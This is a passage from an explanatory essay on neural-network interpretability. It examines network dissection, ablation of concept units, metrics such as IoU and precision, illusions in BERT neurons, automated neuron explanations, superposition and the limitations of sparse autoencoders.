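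Unit 150 in the last layer is named "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. Bau and colleagues don't give the share of positions that airplanes fill, but we can make a rough guess. Five of the 365 scene types involve aviation (airfields and runways, for example), and they make up 1.4 per cent of the test pictures. If airplanes filled a seventh of each of those pictures and appeared nowhere else, they would fill about 0.2 per cent of all positions. An IoU of 9 per cent would then mean that only a tenth of the unit's active positions lie on airplanes, though these would cover about half of the airplane area. Much of the reason so few active positions lie on airplanes is the 1 per cent rule, which would make the unit active on five times as much area as airplanes fill, so at least four-fifths of the active area would have to be something else.

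Bau and colleagues therefore also tested unit 150 without that rule, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object. They classified a picture as an airplane if the unit's peak activation was above 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures classified correctly and the share of other pictures classified correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

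The threshold can also change which concept a unit matches best. In the 2017 experiments, Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as active on only the top 0.5 per cent of positions. At that level, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but with a looser threshold "brown" was the best match for both. In the 2018 study of generators, Bau and colleagues instead chose the most informative threshold for each pair of unit and concept. One unit reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables, but scores from this method can't be compared directly with the 9 per cent for airplanes.

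### Removing units from the classifier

To see whether the classifier uses its named units, Bau and colleagues set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did most damage were ones that dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole sets of units and tested the network on new pictures:

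| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues picked the units whose removal reduced accuracy most, so the drop to 64.0 per cent is unsurprising. It is more informative that these units already had names that make sense for a ski resort, and that removing twenty of them hardly affected accuracy on the other scenes. Across all 365 scenes, removing the twenty most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent on average.

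The result for the four units together doesn't show how much the tree unit contributed. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, puts the loss from removing the snow unit alone at 9 to 10 per cent. The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses the tree unit as a sign of trees, because a unit for dark upright shapes against a white slope could have had the same effect.

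In another experiment in the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units had become less active, and units for beds, people's heads and sofas had become more active in places where there were none. The later layers processed the picture as if it had a bed in it, which Harding counts as misrepresentation. The bed unit would have made no mistake if it stood for whatever pixel patterns make it fire. The experiment suggests that such units can meet Harding's third criterion as well as the first two.

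### Tree units in an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce pictures that resemble its training set. For their tests on trees, Bau and colleagues used a generator trained on 1.26 million photographs of churches. It turns 512 random numbers into a picture through 15 convolutional layers. Dissection works as it does for a classifier, except that the segmentation model marks the trees in the generated picture.

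A tree unit in a generator acts before the picture exists, so its firing helps to produce a tree rather than responding to one, as the classifier's unit does. It therefore fails Fodor's first condition, that trees cause the unit to fire. The information account avoids this problem, because the activation still makes a tree more probable and the direction of causation doesn't matter. But the activation is more like an instruction than a report. If the unit is active and no tree appears, it would be more natural to say that the later layers didn't carry out the instruction than to call the activation false.

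Bau and colleagues ranked the units in the generator's fourth layer by their IoU with trees and set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, this removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. This is better evidence than a correlation. If the units had controlled greenness or texture in general, other parts of the picture would probably have changed too.

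In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues also switched on tree units at new places in a picture, and trees appeared there that fitted the surroundings. Switching on 20 door units added doors in a size and style that suited each building, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The change also had a smaller effect on later layers near trees and sky than on a building. So the effect of door units depends on the rest of the picture, and "draws a door" at best describes what they do in suitable places.

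Nearly half of the tree pixels remained after the 20 units were removed. One likely reason is that other units can also produce trees. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in a generator of living rooms, 65 matched sofas. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose activation predicted large windows with 78.2 per cent accuracy, but the network often drew large windows without it. Classifiers have the same redundancy. Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings and 6 for lamps, each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. A unit named "tree" may therefore represent only some trees, or only part of what the network does with trees, and a group of units may fit the name better than any single unit.

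Removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues guess that the network had not learned to generate conference rooms without chairs. If they are right, how much disappears depends on the kind of scene as well as on whether the researchers picked the right units.

### The segmentation model as judge

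The segmentation model names the units and counts the tree pixels before and after removal, so its errors affect both results. Its mean IoU on objects is only 23.4 per cent. That average covers hundreds of kinds of object, and the model may do much better on trees, but Bau and colleagues give no separate figure. The model also learned from pictures that people had labelled, so "tree" means roughly what the annotators called a tree. It can fail badly on unrealistic pictures, and it detected sky and ground in distorted bedrooms made by an older generator.

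In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues compared the names given by dissection with human ones for the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates images of living rooms. People gave 201 of the units a consistent name. Dissection produced a confident name for 154 of these. Its name was the same word as the human one in 104 cases and usually a close one in the rest. Other people rated the 154 automatic names and accepted 149.

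One of the five rejected names was "ceiling", for a unit that people called "sofa". They had seen the 20 pictures that activated it most, and most of the highlighted regions were sofas. The method had used 1,000 pictures, in which ceilings were more common. The automatic name is arguably the better description of what the unit does, and judging a unit by its top few pictures can be misleading.

Automatic names for classifier units were less accurate in the 2017 experiments. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted the names from dissection 71 per cent of the time and names written by people 91 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic names were even less accurate in earlier layers.

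### Are they really object detectors?

The strongest challenge comes from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), who conclude in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that there are none. They measured how units that network dissection had matched to buses responded to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. Seven of the units came from a VGG-16 network trained on the same kind of scenes as Bau's. Of the 100 pictures that activated each of these seven units most, 53 showed buses for the best unit and 8 for the worst.

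Even 8 is far more than the 0.3 expected by chance, so these units respond to something connected with buses. The evidence against the label is stronger in another network, GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, where the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100 pictures. Dissection had scored that unit on a different set of pictures, so its label may be accurate for some collections of photographs and not for others.

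Gale and colleagues also examined a unit in AlexNet that looks like a monarch butterfly detector. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch pictures, so a threshold that admits only those 60 pictures misses 95 per cent of the monarchs. When they lowered the threshold to best balance misses against false alarms, over 99 per cent of the pictures above it, by their count, showed something other than a monarch.

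Most of the difference between this and the airplane unit's 85.6 per cent comes from how rare the objects are. Airplanes make up 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Suppose the airplane unit gets 85.6 per cent of airplanes right and also 85.6 per cent of everything else. In 1,000 pictures, one from each category, it would fire on about 1.7 airplanes and 144 other things, so about 99 per cent of its firings would be false alarms. The butterfly unit's score at its best threshold corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, higher than the airplane unit's, so Bau's group and Gale's group found similar kinds of unit but reported different measures of them.

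Gale and colleagues admit that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. They think the units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with an object. They didn't remove any units, but they accept an earlier finding that removing the most selective ones hurts recognition of the matching category more than of others. Removal could have the same effect if a unit responded to a feature that is only more common on butterflies than elsewhere. So the removal experiments show that the units matter for particular categories, but the false alarms are a reason to doubt that "butterfly" or "bus" is the right name for what they respond to.

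Researchers were still using and extending network dissection in 2025. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses it to score concept detectors in several image networks, keeps the 4 per cent cut-off, and again finds that more than one detector can respond to the same concept. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) criticises the method's reliance on hand-labelled pictures and favours a successor, CLIP-Dissect, which matches units with words using a model trained on images and text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts many such methods into one framework that also covers directions and dictionary features.

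These extensions do not settle the dispute about detectors. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes network dissection as effective for convolutional image networks but unexplored for newer designs, such as image-generating diffusion models. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the method pioneering but says that later attempts to name neurons still lack a rigorous theory, which it tries to supply.

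## How closely must a unit's activity match the concept?

Bau's group and Gale's group disagreed about object detectors partly because they used different measures. Researchers still have no agreed measure of how well a unit matches a concept, let alone an agreed pass mark. Most of the candidates can be calculated from the same four counts. Suppose that a researcher runs 10,000 images through a network, and 500 of them show trees:

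| | Tree | No tree |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 450 | 475 |
| Unit doesn't fire | 50 | 9,025 |

Recall is the share of the trees on which the unit fires, and precision is the share of the unit's firings on which there is a tree:

- Recall = 450/500 = 90%
- Precision = 450/(450 + 475) = 48.6%
- Balanced accuracy = the average of 450/500 and 9,025/9,500 = 92.5%
- IoU = 450/(450 + 50 + 475) = 46.2%

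Anyone who reads only the recall or the balanced accuracy will think that this is an excellent tree detector, although more than half of its firings are false alarms. (Plain accuracy, the share of images on which the unit agrees with the answer key, is even less use. It is 94.75 per cent here, and a unit that never fired would get 95.) Some other imaginary units show what each measure leaves out:

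| Unit | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit above | 90% | 48.6% | 92.5% | 46.2% |
| Fires on every image | 100% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Fires on one oak and nothing else | 0.2% | 100% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| Fires on 231 trees and nothing else | 46.2% | 100% | 73.1% | 46.2% |
| Same error rates as the unit above, but only 100 of the images show trees | 90% | 15.4% | 92.5% | 15.1% |

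Recall doesn't account for false alarms, or precision for misses. Balanced accuracy reflects both errors but doesn't depend on how rare trees are, so it can be high even when nearly all of a unit's firings are wrong. IoU falls when trees are rare, but a unit with many false alarms can have the same IoU as one that misses half the trees.

These shares are easy to confuse. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often labelled neurons in a scene classifier fire on pictures that don't show the labelled concept. A neuron labelled "central reservation" fired on 95.5 per cent of pictures of central reservations and 85.0 per cent of other pictures. Counting only activations above 40 per cent of the neuron's maximum reduced the second figure to 19.7 per cent. Another neuron, for buffets, exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum on 12.4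 per cent of pictures without a buffet. Dalal and colleagues infer that at most about 12.4 per cent of this neuron's detections are wrong, but this doesn't follow if buffets are rare, as airplanes were for Bau's unit. If one picture in a hundred showed a buffet, about 92 per cent of the neuron's detections would be wrong even if it detected every buffet.

### Testing the measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng compared 18 measures for scoring the description of a unit. Their opening example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Four descriptions of it get these scores:

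| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone can't separate "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. Recall alone can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round. They treat the description as a prediction of whether the neuron fires, so what they call recall is precision here. Both conventions are in use, so readers need to know which one each paper follows before comparing figures across papers.

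Two tests generalise the pets example. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A measure passes if both changes lower the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language networks and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. Five measures passed:

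- IoU.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. For the tree unit it is 63.2 per cent.
- Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the activation and the label rise and fall together.
- Cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds.

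Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 show trees and a unit fires on exactly those. Deleting five of the labels turns five correct firings into apparent false alarms. The IoU falls from 100 to 50 per cent, but balanced accuracy, as calculated above, falls by only 0.025 percentage points, because the five false alarms are a tiny share of the 9,995 images now labelled as having no trees. Balanced accuracy therefore fails the missing-labels test.

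A measure can pass both tests and still be poor. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure separates right from wrong descriptions, using units whose right description is known, mainly the output units of classifiers. Correlation did best, probably because measures that reduce activations to "fires" and "doesn't fire" lose information. Hidden units may behave differently, so this ranking is less certain than the test results.

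### Why the strongest activations mislead

People often name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This requires labeling only a few inputs, but it measures precision at a very high threshold and leaves out everything else the unit does. Gale's butterfly unit looked almost perfect by this method.

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly also depend on the collection searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone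 who used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a name that was probably wrong.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets contained top sentences and which contained random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the top sets for random directions, which are mixtures of neurons. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

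Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction encodes anything. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space of activations, so the top sentences form a different cluster in each collection. A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend also looking at weaker activations.

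Generating an ideal input instead of searching for one has the same problem. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random static. A method that computes the "optimal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

### Automatic explanations

Language models can now write and score descriptions of far more units than people could. For OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on some text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority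 scored poorly and that even good ones might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations with scores of 0.8 or more. For each one, they had another model list words and phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and checked whether these fitted the explanation. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the cases that fitted their explanation (recall), and 50 per cent of their firings fitted it (precision), though this paper also reverses the two names. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

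The correlation between F1 and the GPT-4 score was −0.1, so among these explanations a higher score did not indicate a better match. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the examples used for scoring, which are five texts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal the mistake.

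Later researchers have applied similar methods to features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features fire very rarely, which makes random sampling even less useful. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words). A random sample of 100 tokens has only a 1 per cent chance of containing either. An explanation that mentions only Socrates will usually look perfect, because it correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any token in the sample.

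Their alternative gives a language model the explanation and three examples, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activations, and asks it to rank the examples by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got it right 64.1 per cent of the time for most features and 61.8 per cent for the quarter that contribute most to the total activation. Both figures suggest that the explanations are informative but leave out a good deal. Some of the errors may come from the model doing the ranking.

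Individual labels can fail completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label never activated the feature, which responds to material on the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both examples were selected to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

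When a feature fails to fire on texts that fit its description, either the description is wrong or the feature misses cases of what it represents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates these possibilities by testing the feature without using a description. A language model writes texts similar to ones that activate the feature, and the score is the fraction of the new texts that also activate it. This measures recall for whatever the original texts have in common, but doesn't identify what that is.

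Other projects test explanations while writing them. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 agents that start with a feature's ten strongest text segments and four candidate explanations. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) form a hypothesis about a feature, test it against real activations and refine it. Such testing should catch errors like the one about 2001, if an agent includes "2001" in its tests.

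### The available vocabulary

Network dissection can only choose a single name from its list of concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the names combine with AND, OR and NOT. Their method starts with single concepts, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. For unit 483 in an image network trained on scenes, the search went as follows:

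| Description | IoU |
|---|---|
| River | 0.08 |
| Water | 0.14 |
| Water OR river | 0.15 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Nothing about the unit changed between the rows. With the original list it is a water detector, and with three logical operators it becomes a detector of water that isn't blue. The improvement is also small. (Elsewhere the paper gives the final formula an IoU of 0.13, which would make it worse than "water".)

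Other changes were larger. The best match for unit 106 on the original list was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, mostly kinds of sports ground, raised this to 0.17, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields other than football fields. The best short formula for another unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures suggest that this unit responds to vertical rails, which weren't on the list, so the formula names some things that have rails and would miss a railing on a balcony.

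Average IoU rose from 0.059 for single names to 0.099 for formulas combining up to ten names. Some rise was to be expected, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose the best short one and has more options to try. A long enough formula could merely describe when the unit fired on a particular set of pictures, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a description on different data from those used to find it.

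The list of concepts under study can affect a unit's score even when the description stays the same. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as its association with that concept divided by the sum of its associations with all the concepts under study. If a unit has an association of 0.3 with trees and 0.1 with each of two other concepts, its selectivity for trees is 60 per cent. If the researcher adds seven more concepts, each with an association of 0.1, the unit's selectivity for trees drops to 25 per cent. Knauer and colleagues point out this dependence, and in their study of hospital records, neurons looked more selective for 24 broad categories of diagnosis than for hundreds of narrower ones.

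### Robustness and rival concepts

Wentworth's example was a neuron that responds "robustly" and "specifically" to trees. Responding to trees requires high recall, and responding specifically requires high precision. Responding robustly requires both to stay high when conditions change, which a single average can't show.

If the unit at the start of this section made errors only by missing bare trees and responding to hedges, it might be a perfect detector of green foliage, like the unit in the earlier example. If its errors were instead spread across all kinds of pictures, it would be a poor tree detector with the same scores. The scores would also change with the season when the pictures were taken.

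A better test set would contain groups of pictures on which "tree" and its rivals give different predictions. Here "tree" again means a living tree, and the paintings show familiar trees in leaf:

| Pictures | Tree | Green foliage | Tree-like outline | Familiar species of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare winter trees of familiar species | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| Hedges | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
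| Paintings of trees | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Trees in leaf, of species absent from training | Fires | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |

The researcher should report a firing rate for each group, because an average across groups would bring back the original problem. They also have to decide in advance which images count as trees. If painted trees count, the paintings can no longer distinguish a unit that responds to trees from one that responds to tree-like outlines, so the test needs something else with that outline, such as a branching coat stand. Photographs of the same street before and after someone fells a tree would help rule out the possibility that the unit responds to leafy suburbs.

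Each group needs enough pictures, because even if the unit fires on none of 200 hedges, its true firing rate on hedges could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Because the test deliberately includes many difficult cases, the unit's precision on the test will differ from its precision in ordinary use. To estimate precision in ordinary use, the researcher has to weight each group by how common it is in ordinary pictures.

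How good the rates must be depends on what the label is for. A precision of 48.6 per cent may be fine for picking out photographs that a person will then check, but it is much too low for someone who wants to use the unit to tell whether the network has detected a tree.

Even a perfect match on a finite test set would not rule out every other concept, because some concept agrees with "tree" on every picture in the set and differs from it elsewhere. For just 20 further pictures, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways of sorting them that fit the same test results. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that an explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" covers infinitely many phrases, including "the year before 2002", and any test can try only some of them.

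Many of these rivals, such as "tree, except in photographs taken on a Tuesday", are too contrived to worry about. But units do match some strange ones, like whatever Bau's bed units responded to in the altered picture of a ski resort. No number of ordinary photographs of bedrooms and ski slopes would have revealed this response.

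## Is a single neuron the right thing to test?

Wentworth suspects that single neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts, and many named neurons also fire on things that don't fit their name. One common explanation is polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds equally to trees and cars won't be a good tree detector at any threshold. But the layer as a whole may still distinguish the two if other neurons respond to them differently.

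### Three concepts in two neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Imagine a layer with two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three concepts to represent. Each concept, when present, adds a fixed amount to each neuron:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5 | −0.87 |
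| Car | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 |

Drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, the three rows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 has the same activation for a tree as for a car, and neuron 2 is positive only for cars, so neither would pass for a tree detector. The tree's own direction works better. To measure how far the activations a₁ and a₂ point that way, multiply each by the tree's entry in the table and add the results:

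tree score = 0.5a₁ − 0.87a₂

A tree alone scores 1, and a car or a dog alone scores −0.5. This −0.5 is interference, the amount that one concept adds to another's score. The scores for cars and dogs work in the same way:

| In the picture | Activations | Tree score | Car score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | (0.5, −0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tree and car | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Tree, car and dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

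With a threshold of 0.25, the scores give the right answer for any picture with one or two of the concepts. With all three, the activations cancel out and look the same as for an empty picture. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

Larger layers have much less interference. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 numbers per layer. If 20 other concepts are present, their contributions partly cancel and add up to about √20 × 0.02, or 0.09, compared with 1 for the concept itself. Such a layer could hold far more than 2,304 concepts.

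### Directions

A researcher with labelled pictures can find a tree direction by training a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the layer's activations. The researcher can test this direction in the same way as a neuron, since a neuron is just the direction in which only one activation counts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that someone could mix a layer's activations together and undo the mixing in the next step without changing the network's outputs. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to treat the original neurons as the basic units.

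Directions also have limits, because adding them together loses word order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). If sentences were represented this way, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activations. The researchers propose that networks combine each word with its role in the sentence. In one experiment, they edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A test of whether a network represents who is chasing whom would have to look for these combinations of word and role, because a direction for "dogs" doesn't show which role the dogs have.

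### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which works as follows:

1. Run text through the network and record the layer's activations as a list of numbers, x.
2. Compute how active each feature in the dictionary is: zⱼ = f(wⱼ · x + bⱼ). The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding, as in the tree score, and f turns negative numbers into zero.
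3. Rebuild the layer's activations from the active features: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c. Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j.
4. Calculate the loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).
5. Adjust the w's, b's, d's and c to lower the average loss over many inputs.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The directions need a fixed length, here 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the d's and shrinking the z's. Dictionaries have many more features than the layer has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for the 2,304 numbers in a layer of Gemma.

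Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. In the two-neuron layer, one possible dictionary has the tree, car and dog directions as its features. Another has the neurons themselves, with separate features for positive and negative activations. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which depends on the sum of the feature activations. For a tree alone, that sum is 1 with the concept dictionary and 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 with the neuron dictionary. For a tree with a car, the sums are 2 and 1. The neuron dictionary therefore has the lower loss if trees and cars nearly always appear together, even though none of its features stands for a single concept.

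Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, and JumpReLU gives every feature a learned threshold.

### Splitting and absorption

The same arithmetic explains two problems that Barez and colleagues list among the failure modes of SAEs. Suppose that a network represents an oak by adding a "tree" direction and a perpendicular "oak" direction, each with strength 1, and does the same for spruces. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, that feature will probably fire on both species. If it has room for two, training can lower the error by using one for oaks and one for spruces, which is called feature splitting. If the two species are equally common, the best single feature's recall for trees then falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although the network hasn't changed.

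Absorption is harder to notice. If the dictionary has separate features for "tree" and "oak", both are active on an oak, and the penalty applies to their total activation of 2. If the "oak" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the oak by itself with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so the loss is lower if the "tree" feature stays off. The "tree" feature then fires on every kind of tree except oaks. Its precision is perfect, and all its top examples show trees, so only a test of recall on oaks would reveal the gap.

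Leask and others found that features vary with the size of the dictionary and concluded that they are not canonical units, as cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). So whether a network has "a feature for trees" can depend on the dictionary size someone chose.

### Fidelity and stability

Hu and colleagues are more optimistic. They look for "representational atoms", basic units that they judge by two criteria. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the units can reconstruct:

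R² = 1 − (total squared error of the reconstruction) / (total squared distance of the activations from their average)

Stability measures whether the units can still be told apart when several are active. Let K be the largest number of units active at once and μ the largest overlap between any two. If μ < 1/(2K − 1), no two different combinations of up to K units can produce the same activations. The three concepts in two neurons have overlaps of size 0.5, which meets the condition for K = 1, where the limit is 1. They don't meet it for K = 2, where the limit is 1/3, and a tree with a car gives the same activations, (1, 0), as a dog with strength −1.

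Real dictionaries have a few badly overlapping pairs, so the stability score is the largest share q for which the condition holds when μ and K are replaced by the values that a share q of cases don't exceed. (Hu and colleagues also adjust how they measure overlap, to correct for a direction that most activations have in common.)

Neurons had high fidelity and low stability in three language models. The high fidelity is unsurprising, since the units have to reconstruct the neurons' own activations. Features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, were generally more stable but lost information. In the tests on Wikipedia and Wikidata, their average fidelity was between 66 and 77 per cent and their stability between 67 and 92 per cent. Hu and colleagues then trained their own SAEs, which have separate thresholds for positive and negative activations. These reached at least 85 per cent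 fidelity and 98 per cent stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

More stable dictionaries also had features that were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 settings. For each dictionary, Hu and colleagues took ten features and up to ten inputs that activated each one, then counted the inputs in the largest group that shared a meaning. This resembles a test of precision and doesn't count misses, where an input has the meaning but doesn't activate the feature. The correlation is also just among SAEs, so it supports the case against neurons only indirectly.

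The mathematical guarantee is weaker than a score near 100 per cent suggests, because it requires every pair of units to meet the condition. A dictionary of 147,456 features has about 11 billion pairs, so even at a stability of 99.8 per cent, about 20 million pairs could overlap too much. Hu and colleagues also prove that an SAE with thresholds can identify the atoms, but their proof assumes the SAE already has the right directions and doesn't show that training would find them.

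### When the right answer is known

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training finds the true directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and the right sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance (the same measure as Hu's fidelity). When some directions were much more common than others, as is usual in real networks, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

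These artificial data are more crowded than a layer of Gemma with 20 active concepts. The earlier formula gives an interference of about 0.45 for these data, compared with 0.09 for Gemma. But the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features. If "tree" is a rare concept, an SAE with high reconstruction accuracy may have no feature close to the direction for "tree".

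### Scores that random dictionaries also reach

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. One version kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). A language model wrote descriptions of 200 features and used them to predict which texts activate each feature. Its accuracy was 0.88 for this version and 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. Guessing would give 0.5.

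This comparison makes SAEs look worse than they are. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is far more than the 0.02 typical of random directions in this layer. Korznikov and colleagues restricted only the d's in this version, so training could still freely adjust the w's, which determine when a feature fires.

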